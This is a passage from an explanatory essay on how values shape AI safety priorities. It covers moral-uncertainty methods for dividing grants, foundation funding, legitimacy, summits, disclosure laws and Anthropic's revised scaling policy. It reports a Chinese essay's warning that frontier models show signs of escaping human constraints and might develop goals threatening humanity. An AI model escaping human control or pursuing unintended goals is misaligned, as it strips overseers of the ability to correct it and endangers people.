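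| Humans die, and survivors would have gone on to a very long and far better future | 77% |

The first result is weaker evidence against Parfit's view than it seems, because the test is harder than his. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. To judge the second difference greater, a person must think the loss of humanity's future is at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. The final step in Parfit's comparison kills 80 million, so someone who gives the future a modest value could agree with him and still be among the 77 per cent who did not find extinction uniquely bad here.

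The other versions suggest why so few people chose extinction. The share doubles when nobody dies, so the immediate deaths seem to distract people from the future. The reminder has a similar effect without changing what happens to anyone alive. Many people apparently care about future generations but don't think of them unless prompted. The reminder could hint at the answer the researchers want, although half of the participants who saw it still didn't give that answer.

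The last version is the most favourable to longtermism and the least natural. It stipulates that humanity would last a very long time and that life would be wonderful, both of which longtermists themselves dispute. Under those assumptions, about three-quarters of people judged in line with an impersonal view. But their judgement depends on how good the future is. A person who expects the future to be like the present, or worse, could share their values and not see extinction as a unique loss.

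In a separate, smaller sample of people working to reduce existential risk, a large majority found extinction uniquely bad even without prompting. This is some of the best evidence that they differ from the public in what they value or habitually think about, not only in their forecasts.

Caviola later worked with Matthew Coleman, Joshua Lewis and Geoffrey Goodwin on *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. It tests whether people's concern about extinction leads them to prioritise preventing it, though it is not an exact replication of the earlier work. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. Giving them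 reasons to rank prevention higher had little effect.

That threshold measures values better than most polls about the pace of AI, because it separates how likely people think extinction is from how likely it would have to be for them to make preventing it the top priority. It is far higher than Bostrom's total utilitarian could accept, and higher than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would suggest if there were a cheap way to lower the risk. People were ranking extinction against other problems that governments must deal with, and a problem can deserve a great deal of money without coming first, so the threshold doesn't mean they would tolerate a 29 per cent risk.

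## How should funders divide money when values conflict?

A private foundation doesn't have to win votes, so it can spend its money on whatever its directors think matters most. But they may be unsure what that is, or may disagree. Suppose the directors of the foundation with $10 million are 90 per cent confident that only people alive now count, and 10 per cent confident that future people count equally. Grant A, which lowers the risk of extinction, saves 800 lives in expectation on the first view and 80,800 on the second. Grant B saves 2,000 on either view. Philosophers have proposed several methods for deciding under moral uncertainty, and these methods lead to very different choices in this case.

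### Following one view or weighing them all

The simplest method is to act on whichever view you find most likely, which here means giving everything to B. This avoids any comparison between views, but Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result depends on how we divide up the views. Suppose the directors' 90 per cent is split equally among ten slightly different views, some based on lives saved and others on years of life. Each gets 9 per cent, so the view that counts future people, at 10 per cent, is now the most likely. All the money goes to A, although the directors are still 90 per cent sure that B is better.

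Choosing the option that is most likely to be right solves this problem and favours B again. But it ignores how much is at stake, so B would still win even if A protected a trillion future people and B saved just one more living person than A.

A third method, maximising expected moral value, takes the stakes into account. The directors score each grant on each view, multiply each score by their confidence in the view, and add the results:

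- Grant A: 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 80,800 = 8,800
- Grant B: 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 2,000

All the money therefore goes to A, and it would even if the directors were only 2 per cent confident that future people count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One of their arguments is that people who are unsure about facts already multiply probabilities by outcomes, so people who are unsure about morality should do the same.

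This method divides a budget only when each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A's score is 4.4 times B's, so the foundation should switch to B only once another dollar for A does less than 23 per cent as much good as the first dollar did.

### Comparing lives across moral views

The total of 8,800 adds lives saved on one moral view to lives saved on another. This assumes that one living person counts equally on both views, which seems natural, but the directors could instead assume that human extinction is equally bad on both. Because the second view counts 101 people for every one that the first counts, each life on the second view would then be worth 1/101 as much. On this scale, B scores higher than A, at about 1,800 to 800. The directors could not use any evidence about AI to choose between the two scales.

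Some philosophers doubt that moral theories share a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) contrasts a theory that only permits or forbids actions with one that only ranks outcomes from better to worse. A funder has similar trouble comparing a right not to be put at risk with a number of lives.

One remedy is to score every view's options on the same scale, with 1 for the best available option and 0 for the worst. B would then beat A by 0.9 to 0.1. But a view on which the choice matters enormously would have no more influence than one on which it hardly matters.

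If the directors keep one living person as the common unit, a single view can decide the whole budget even when they almost completely reject it. Suppose there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Grant A would protect 10 million of them, and the directors should choose it if they had even a one in 8,000 confidence that future people count. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives, a confidence of one in 80 trillion would be enough.

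Other unlikely views could dominate a funder's decisions in the same way. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes an imaginary woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But there are about 10¹⁹ insects, more than a billion for every person, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their possible suffering. This is another form of the fanaticism that troubles longtermists, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that Heiyau is making a mistake.

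### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a method he was developing with Toby Ord. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. In Bostrom's example, someone who is 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent confident in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risk.

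The foundation's parliament would have 90 delegates for people alive now and 10 for the view that counts future people too. In an ordinary vote, the 90 could ignore the 10. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord favour the same rule because it gives even a large majority a reason to seek a compromise.

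With only A and B available, the delegates have nothing to bargain over, and B wins by 90 votes to 10. A third option, grant C, would pay for cleaner air in hospitals. It would save 1,300 people from ordinary infections and lower the risk of extinction from a pandemic by 0.75 in ten million. That comes to 1,900 lives if only living people count and 61,900 if future people count as well.

If the delegates voted for their first choices, they would expect a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of A. That is worth 1,880 lives on the first view and 9,880 on the second. Both groups do better with C, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it. Maximising expected value would still lead to A, by 8,800 to 7,900, and following the favourite view would lead to B.

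A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. Suppose the directors are equally confident in three views, which rank the grants A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The foundation's decision would depend on which two grants it happened to compare.

### Bargaining over the budget

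Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining without voting, based on a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each way of spending the money, you work out how much better it is, according to each view, than a fallback called the disagreement point. You raise each of these gains to the power of your confidence in the view and multiply the results. The best option is the one with the highest product.

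Take each view's worst option as the fallback. For the first view this is giving everything to A, and for the second it is giving everything to B. If A gets a share s of the budget, the product is

[1,200 × (1 − s)]^0.9 × [78,800 × s]^0.1,

which is highest when s is 0.1. Grant A therefore gets $1 million and grant B gets $9 million. The numbers 1,200 and 78,800 show how much is at stake on each view, but they raise the product for every possible split by the same factor, so they don't affect which split is best. This is why the method needs no common unit and why, in this case, higher stakes don't let one view swamp the other.

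The result depends on the fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely convincing way to choose one. If the foundation would spend nothing without an agreement, A's share would rise to 14 per cent.

They also find two faults in the method. It treats a $1 million grant to A as no better than a 10 per cent chance of giving A the whole $10 million, but people who want to divide their money between causes are rarely just as happy to leave the decision to chance.

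The other fault is that the result changes when you consider several decisions together. In one example, Jenny is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to preventing extinction. If she considers the choices separately, the method leads her to toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, it leads her to let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, because each view then decides the choice that is more important according to that view. A foundation that approves grants one by one could miss this kind of compromise.

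In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of maximising expected value. They softened this in the published paper, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, and found bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a version in which each view has an imaginary representative, who starts with a share of the money equal to your confidence in that view. The representatives can trade, but if no trade would help them both, each spends their own share. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar split for a donor torn between health charities and charities for the future. In the two-grant case, A again gets a tenth.

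Trade helps when two views would otherwise work against each other. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a donor is torn between wanting more happy people to be born and believing it is wrong to create anyone. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. On both views, it would be better to buy malaria nets. A funder torn between accelerationism and a pause could waste money in the same way by paying for rival campaigns. Defences against pandemics might appeal to both sides.

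The next table shows what each method recommends if the parliament votes on whole grants and the other methods can divide the budget freely.

| Method | Only A and B available | C available too |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite view | All to B | All to B |
| Maximise expected value, with a living person as the common unit | All to A | All to A |
| Maximise expected value, with an equal say for each view | All to B | All to C, by a tiny margin |
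| Moral parliament | All to B | All to C |
| Nash bargaining, with each view's worst option as the fallback | 10% to A, 90% to B | All to C |
| Representatives who own shares and can trade | 10% to A, 90% to B | 67% to C, 33% to B |

The directors could also be uncertain about which of these methods is right, and no higher method settles that. But four of the six methods in the table favour C when it is available, so a funder with mixed values may do better to search for projects like C than to refine its confidence in each view.

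### How Coefficient Giving splits its money

Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists were dividing billions of dollars in roughly this way before any theory of moral uncertainty supported the practice. Their main example is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

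Karnofsky explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he was one of the organisation's leaders. He wrote that many comparisons between causes depend on very debatable questions, such as whether a chicken matters perhaps a tenth as much as a human or hardly at all. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews. One favours measurable improvements in health and well-being, often for the world's poorest people. The others give priority to preventing global catastrophes, to scientific and technological progress, and to animals.

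Coefficient Giving argues for splitting money between causes. It considers the objection that philanthropists, unlike investors, don't need to diversify to avoid bankruptcy and so could put everything on the best bet. Its main reply is that people with different values may have no neutral way to decide which bet is best. It also argues that each worldview has a limited number of excellent projects, and that working in several areas makes it easier to move money when its opinions change. It thinks smaller donors, or those with firmer convictions, may reasonably choose one area.

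The main reply, that worldviews share no common moral scale, is weaker than it looks because Coefficient Giving's worldviews combine values with beliefs about facts. Two people who both give moral weight only to those alive today could favour different worldviews, with one prioritising health and the other preventing catastrophe, because they disagree about the size of the risk. They could still compare the options in lives saved, so the lack of a common moral scale gives them no reason to split the budget.

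Changes in beliefs about facts, rather than in values, also seem to explain much of Coefficient Giving's recent spending on AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, out of more than $1 billion in total giving. More capable models had made safety experiments more practical, and the field was short of money and skilled people rather than promising ideas. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that he initially doubted whether the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought and repeatedly expected progress to slow.

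A much larger increase went to global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, an increase it described as a one-off surge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve lives at low cost. Coefficient Giving estimates that its earlier support for GiveWell's recommendations, a little over $1 billion across a decade, saved more than 100,000 lives.

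GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). It may have to work hard to spend that much well. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving asks whether the field has enough concrete plans and enough leaders to use the new money. If it doesn't, each extra dollar will do less good, which gives even a funder with only one set of values a reason to spread money more widely.

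The $1 billion is more than six times the previous year's technical safety grants, but this doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving considers health six times as important. Nearly all its funds were due to have larger budgets in 2026, so the increase for GiveWell need not reduce funding for AI safety. Berger had also warned in March that AI grants might not grow dramatically that year, partly because staff time was scarce. But he wrote that some budget decisions between worldviews were still "zero-sum".

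Coefficient Giving says it has no "precise formula" and generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It doesn't disclose how confident it is in each one, what share of the budget each receives, or how it turns confidence into dollars. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a large grant reflects a moral judgement and how much it reflects the supply of good projects.

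According to the letter, Coefficient Giving has also tried to make the last dollar in each fund do about as much good as the last dollar in any other, within and sometimes across causes. This aim fits awkwardly with the policy, because pursuing it across worldviews would require the common scale that Coefficient Giving doubts exists.

Without such a scale, fixed budgets can waste money. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects that they imply inconsistent values, though the paper claims little knowledge of how Open Philanthropy made decisions. Suppose that each year an extra $5,000 for health saves one living person, while the same sum spent on AI safety would protect 2 future people in the first year and 200 in the second. A funder with fixed budgets treats one living person as worth 2 future people in the first year and 200 in the second. If it moved $5,000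 from safety to health in the first year and $5,000 back in the second, it would save just as many living people and protect 198 more future ones. Representatives who could trade across years would make that exchange.

### Funders with other starting points

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It asks several recommenders to judge applicants. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve that shows how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The funders draw similar curves to show how much money they would entrust to each recommender. A program then simulates the recommenders spending their shares a little at a time, each always choosing the applicant whose next dollar they value most. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the funders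 make the final decisions.

Suppose three recommenders control $1 million each. One gives a small laboratory 10 out of 10 and the other two give it 2, while all three give an established institute 5. The institute has the higher average score, 5 to 4.7, but under the fund's method the first recommender's money can still go to the laboratory. This helps unusual projects, at the risk of funding some that most recommenders think are poor. The fund's purpose is humanity's long-term survival and flourishing, so its method is better suited to disagreements about how to achieve that goal than about the goal itself.

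Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, starts from different values and wants ordinary people to have a say in how AI develops. It launched in October 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Most of this work concerns fairness, power and AI safety in the broad sense. The planned spending averages $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025.

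The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could spend far more than either. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), the foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. In October 2025 it promised an initial $25 billion for health, including cures for diseases, and for protecting society against harms from AI. People who want faster medical progress and people who put safety first could each support one of these purposes, but the foundation did not say in its announcement how it would divide the money between the two.

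### The money from Anthropic

Anthropic and its founders have promised sums on a similar scale. The company plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation set by November's stock market launch. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the launch price. Together, the pledges come to more than 20 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

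AI safety may receive only a small part of this. Olson reports that Anthropic will keep much of its safety research inside the company, and that it has named work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for the fund. Charities that work on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff, many of whom can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders have only promised to give, and the value of their pledges changes with the share price. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

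The founders also have a conflict of interest. At the launch price they would keep shares worth about $28 billion, and both those shares and the ones they give away are worth more if Anthropic does well. They would lose money, and have less to donate, if they funded a successful campaign to pause AI development or impose costly rules on Anthropic. They might fund such work anyway, but others have reason to check whether they do.

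The conflict is more direct for the public benefit fund, because Anthropic will own it outright. If the fund supports safety research, some applicants will be people whose job is to find fault with Anthropic's models, and they may soften their criticism in the hope of getting a grant. Anthropic says the fund's shares won't be used for lobbying or political donations. That prevents the company from using the fund to buy political influence, but it also means the fund can't pay others to lobby for stricter laws.

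Other safety funders have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn, Tuna and Moskovitz were all early investors. A spokesperson said that Tuna and Moskovitz had moved their stake into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally. This deals with private gain, but a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares could still increase the money available for causes they support. Selling the shares and letting independent trustees choose the grants would reduce the conflict further.

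### Should a few donors set the priorities?

A donor's moral views can affect thousands of lives. In October, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death", listing it among the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. The judgement isn't absurd, since an adult may have plans and dependants that an infant lacks, but an infant loses more years of life. If grant B's 2,000 people were all infants and grant A's 800 were all adults, counting an adult's death as 2.5 times worse would make the grants equal, even if the donor gave future people no weight. Reasonable people disagree about how to weigh an adult's death against an infant's, and the infants' parents would have no say in the donor's choice.

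Dividing a budget among several worldviews doesn't fully answer this objection, because the donor chooses the worldviews. None of Coefficient Giving's four worldviews centres on rights or fairness, as many AI ethicists would. A moral parliament has the same limitation, since it has no delegates for views its owner finds implausible. Berger has said he does not expect his organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive. More donors would help only if they brought different values, and many of the new fortunes come from the same few companies.

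The best reply is that private donors can support causes that governments and markets neglect. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The first full cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. A public agency that had to justify every grant to voters might well have refused to fund the original project.

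But the same example also supports the objection. One donor's early choice influenced who entered the field, and MATS graduates now make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. The case for letting private donors follow unusual convictions is strongest when a cause is small and nobody else will fund it. The case is much weaker when a few donors supply most of a large field's money, because researchers who disagree with them have few other places to apply.

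Smaller funders can correct some of the imbalance if they consider total funding and not only their own budgets. Suppose other donors give $98 million to grants like B and $2 million to grants like A. If our foundation wants a tenth of all the money to go to grants like A, it should give them $9 million of its $10 million, rather than a tenth of its own budget, $1 million. If the other donors gave $9.8 billion and $200 million instead, even the foundation's whole budget would raise the share going to grants like A only from 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

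## How should governments and AI companies decide when citizens disagree?

A government that puts AI safety first can tax people to pay for it, forbid them to train a model and imprison them if they disobey. Its decisions bind citizens who think a catastrophe is unlikely, and patients who would accept the risk for a chance of a cure. It therefore needs legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind people who disagree with them. A foundation with the same priority mostly doesn't, because it gives away its own money and nobody has to accept a grant. A wise policy can still lack legitimacy, for instance if a minister imposes it without legal authority.

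A government also needs to justify inaction. If it lets a company launch a dangerous system, people who never accepted the risk have to bear it, and the police will protect the company's data centres from anyone who tries to stop the launch by force.

### Counting votes

The most familiar answer is majority decision. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people disagree about justice as well as about their interests, and that giving each person one vote respects them all without first deciding who is right.

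Majorities can also be good at judging facts. Suppose each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right about whether a system is safe, and they judge independently. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, implies that a majority of 1,001 such voters would be right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. If each voter had only a 49 per cent chance, the larger majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voters who follow the same news also don't judge independently, and the theorem doesn't cover how much risk is worth taking.

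Equal votes also don't reflect how much each person has to lose. A bare majority who would like slightly cheaper services can outvote a large minority who fear for their lives. Majority rule is easiest to accept when the losers can win next time, but no later election can reverse extinction or bring back patients who died during a pause. Requiring a two-thirds majority to launch superintelligence would protect those who fear it, but would also let just over a third of voters keep a cure from everyone else.

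### Reasons that everyone could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that even a majority should justify coercion on fundamental questions with reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. By this standard, a minister could restrict a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, since people of almost every outlook want to avoid being killed. The minister could not appeal to the trillions of happy lives that might fill the Virgo Supercluster, because many reasonable citizens reject the impersonal view. Andreessen's enthusiasm for "leaps into the unknown" would fail as a reason for speed in the same way.

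Public reason suits narrow AI safety quite well, because the case for it can rest on protecting people now alive. But public reason only determines which considerations count, not how much weight each should get. "It will save lives" is a public reason both for delaying a dangerous system and for launching one that cures diseases.

Critics also point out that reasonable people disagree about justice and forecasts as well as religion. If a government could act only on claims that no reasonable person rejects, it could not act when the evidence was disputed. This would favour AI companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of liberty does.

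### Asking a random sample

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. In 2019, researchers in England held two five-day juries on AI, with 18 people each. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

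The jurors had to choose between systems that made more accurate decisions and systems that could better explain them. They favoured accuracy in two medical cases, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. They gave explanations at least as much weight for screening job applicants and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme, because they thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and make bias easier to find and correct.

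These answers reveal more about values than most polls do, because jurors had to give up some of one goal to get more of another. They also suggest that a single ranking of goals for all AI would suit nobody. But no juror had to weigh a cure against a risk of extinction, and 36 people are a small sample. Even if they had been selected at random, the margin of error on a 60-40 split would be about 16 percentage points.

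The organisers of an assembly have a lot of influence because they choose the question and the experts. One evening's talk raised the Harvard audience's estimates of extinction risk. Nobody elects the members, and governments can ignore their recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland found a better arrangement for abortion. An assembly recommended changing the law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. An assembly on AI could likewise work out the options and leave the choice to a public vote.

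### People without a vote

Future people and foreigners can't vote in a national election, although a failed AI launch could kill the foreigners and prevent the future people from existing. Public reason offers future people some protection. Rawls held that each generation should save for the next as it would want earlier ones to have saved for it. This gives us a reason to leave our descendants decent institutions, but it doesn't clearly require us to have any descendants.

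Citizens' assemblies can represent people who have no vote in a country's elections, such as foreigners and future generations. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change. In the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to argue as if they were living in 2060. Wales instead has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them.

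All these arrangements except the Global Assembly depend on living people guessing what absent people would want. Such guesses are reliable enough about whether our descendants would like to live under a dictator, but much less so about whether conscious AI systems would make worthy successors, because who our descendants are depends on the answer.

### From safety to impact

Governments often describe AI's dangers in ways that reflect their own position. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, contrasts an American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models with a European emphasis on ethics and a Chinese one on safety as a global public good. It argues that the American framing makes US companies seem both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The recent series of international summits shows that the US government no longer puts this emphasis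 on existential risk.

| Summit | Official name | Emphasis in the official texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | "Safe, innovative and inclusive" AI |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Wider access to AI, first in the list of priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | "People, Planet and Progress" |

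The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vice-President JD Vance said there that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government objected instead that the text said too little about national security and global governance. Both countries later joined more than 80 others in endorsing the non-binding New Delhi declaration.

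In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The official announcement said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Britain therefore kept much of AI safety in the narrow sense and gave up part of it in the broad sense.

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced that it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Concentrating on demonstrable risks involves a value judgement, because it puts the burden of proof on those who fear a danger, contrary to the precautionary principle. Despite its new name, the center continued to test advanced models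 for dangerous abilities.

### Development and security together in China

China's leaders usually mention development and security together. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival.

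Western campaigners respond to that danger by calling for a pause, but Qing Yuan argues that governments should set safety limits that nobody may cross and keep AI under human control, while leaving industry room to experiment. The essay also treats exclusion as a danger, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It condemns export controls for widening the gap. It also argues that rules are hard to agree on partly because Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries give more weight to a fair chance to develop.

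Pairing two goals does not settle which should give way when they conflict. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the journal's website, 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026) presents China's approach as a middle way. Zhong Yan criticises the European Union for regulation that hinders innovation and the United States for leaving safety to the market.

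Other Chinese statements do rank the two goals, but in opposite orders. The AI researcher Zeng Yi told the Party newspaper, 人民日报 (People's Daily, 2026), that it would be better to slow down a little and make safety solid than to rush into irreversible danger. But The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported in September that China had rejected Silicon Valley's warnings of extinction as "fearmongering" and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

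These differences haven't ruled out cooperation. According to jacquesthibs, President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury Secretary said both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's brief record of the meeting adds little detail, so it is too early to tell what either side would give up.

### Disclosure or prohibition

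Two American states require AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Both laws reflect the view that the public is entitled to know about dangers it did not choose, so they serve accountability as well as prevention.

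The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If the two thresholds are equally serious, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million of damage, about 1.7 times the US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021. Both thresholds are far below extinction, so a legislator could support this law without any view about the distant future.

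Neither California's law nor New York's sets a limit on acceptable risk. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its plan must publish its reasons within 30 days, but regulators don't have to accept them. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers, since each earns more than $500 million. Disclosure therefore has to work mainly through embarrassment, lawsuits and better-informed voters.

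The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A disclosure law lets a company take the risk if it explains itself, but this bill would forbid that however good the explanation and however large the benefits the company expects. A ban makes sense if nobody has the right to risk everyone's life, or if the danger is so large that weighing each case would be too slow.

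Opponents object that the definitions are too broad, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that the ban would criminalise today's AI. In November Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This would restrict fewer useful products, but regulators would still have to distinguish prohibited research from ordinary programming with AI tools.

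### Building what you fear

AI companies can expose people to risks they never accepted, so questions about legitimacy apply to them even though they can't tax or imprison anyone. Anthropic's position is unusual because its leaders say advanced AI might be catastrophic and build it anyway. According to a researcher who resigned in September, staff there understand the danger but believe that no rival will act as responsibly, and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build powerful AI safely (Fortune, 2026).

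Whether Anthropic's participation lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk would be 10 per cent without Anthropic. If Anthropic takes part, it has a 30 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. If a rival builds it first, the extra competition may have made that rival less careful. Anthropic's participation lowers the total risk only if the risk when a rival wins stays below about 12 per cent. A careful company could therefore make the world more dangerous by making its competitors hurry slightly more.

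Even if the calculation favours Anthropic, a contractualist could still ask what entitles it to impose the remaining risk. Anthropic has responded with public promises about its own conduct. In 2023 it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

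### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and no longer committed itself to pausing alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to stop the company from calling the risk low but not enough to prove that it was high.
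- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so rules that bound every company were unlikely to arrive soon.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements. A report by the research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It adds a published list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models.

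Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, since the earlier promise had an escape clause if competitors did not take equivalent precautions. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

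They still object that a pause would have strongly signalled that the danger was serious, and that admitting high risk in a report that justifies a launch will not have the same effect. They say other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. And they argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

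The new policy is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul. Its use of marginal risk, the danger one company adds to what its rivals are already doing, creates another problem. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly help, so all five could go ahead even if each considered the total risk unacceptable. Anthropic requires its board and a separate trust to approve decisions that rely partly on this reasoning. This is a useful check, but neither body represents the people at risk.

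People who care more about present harms have also criticized the policy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since the policy's first version and neglected the harm existing chatbots do. On this view, Anthropic had less of a commitment to abandon because it never put AI safety in the broad sense first.

### "Not a safe AI company"

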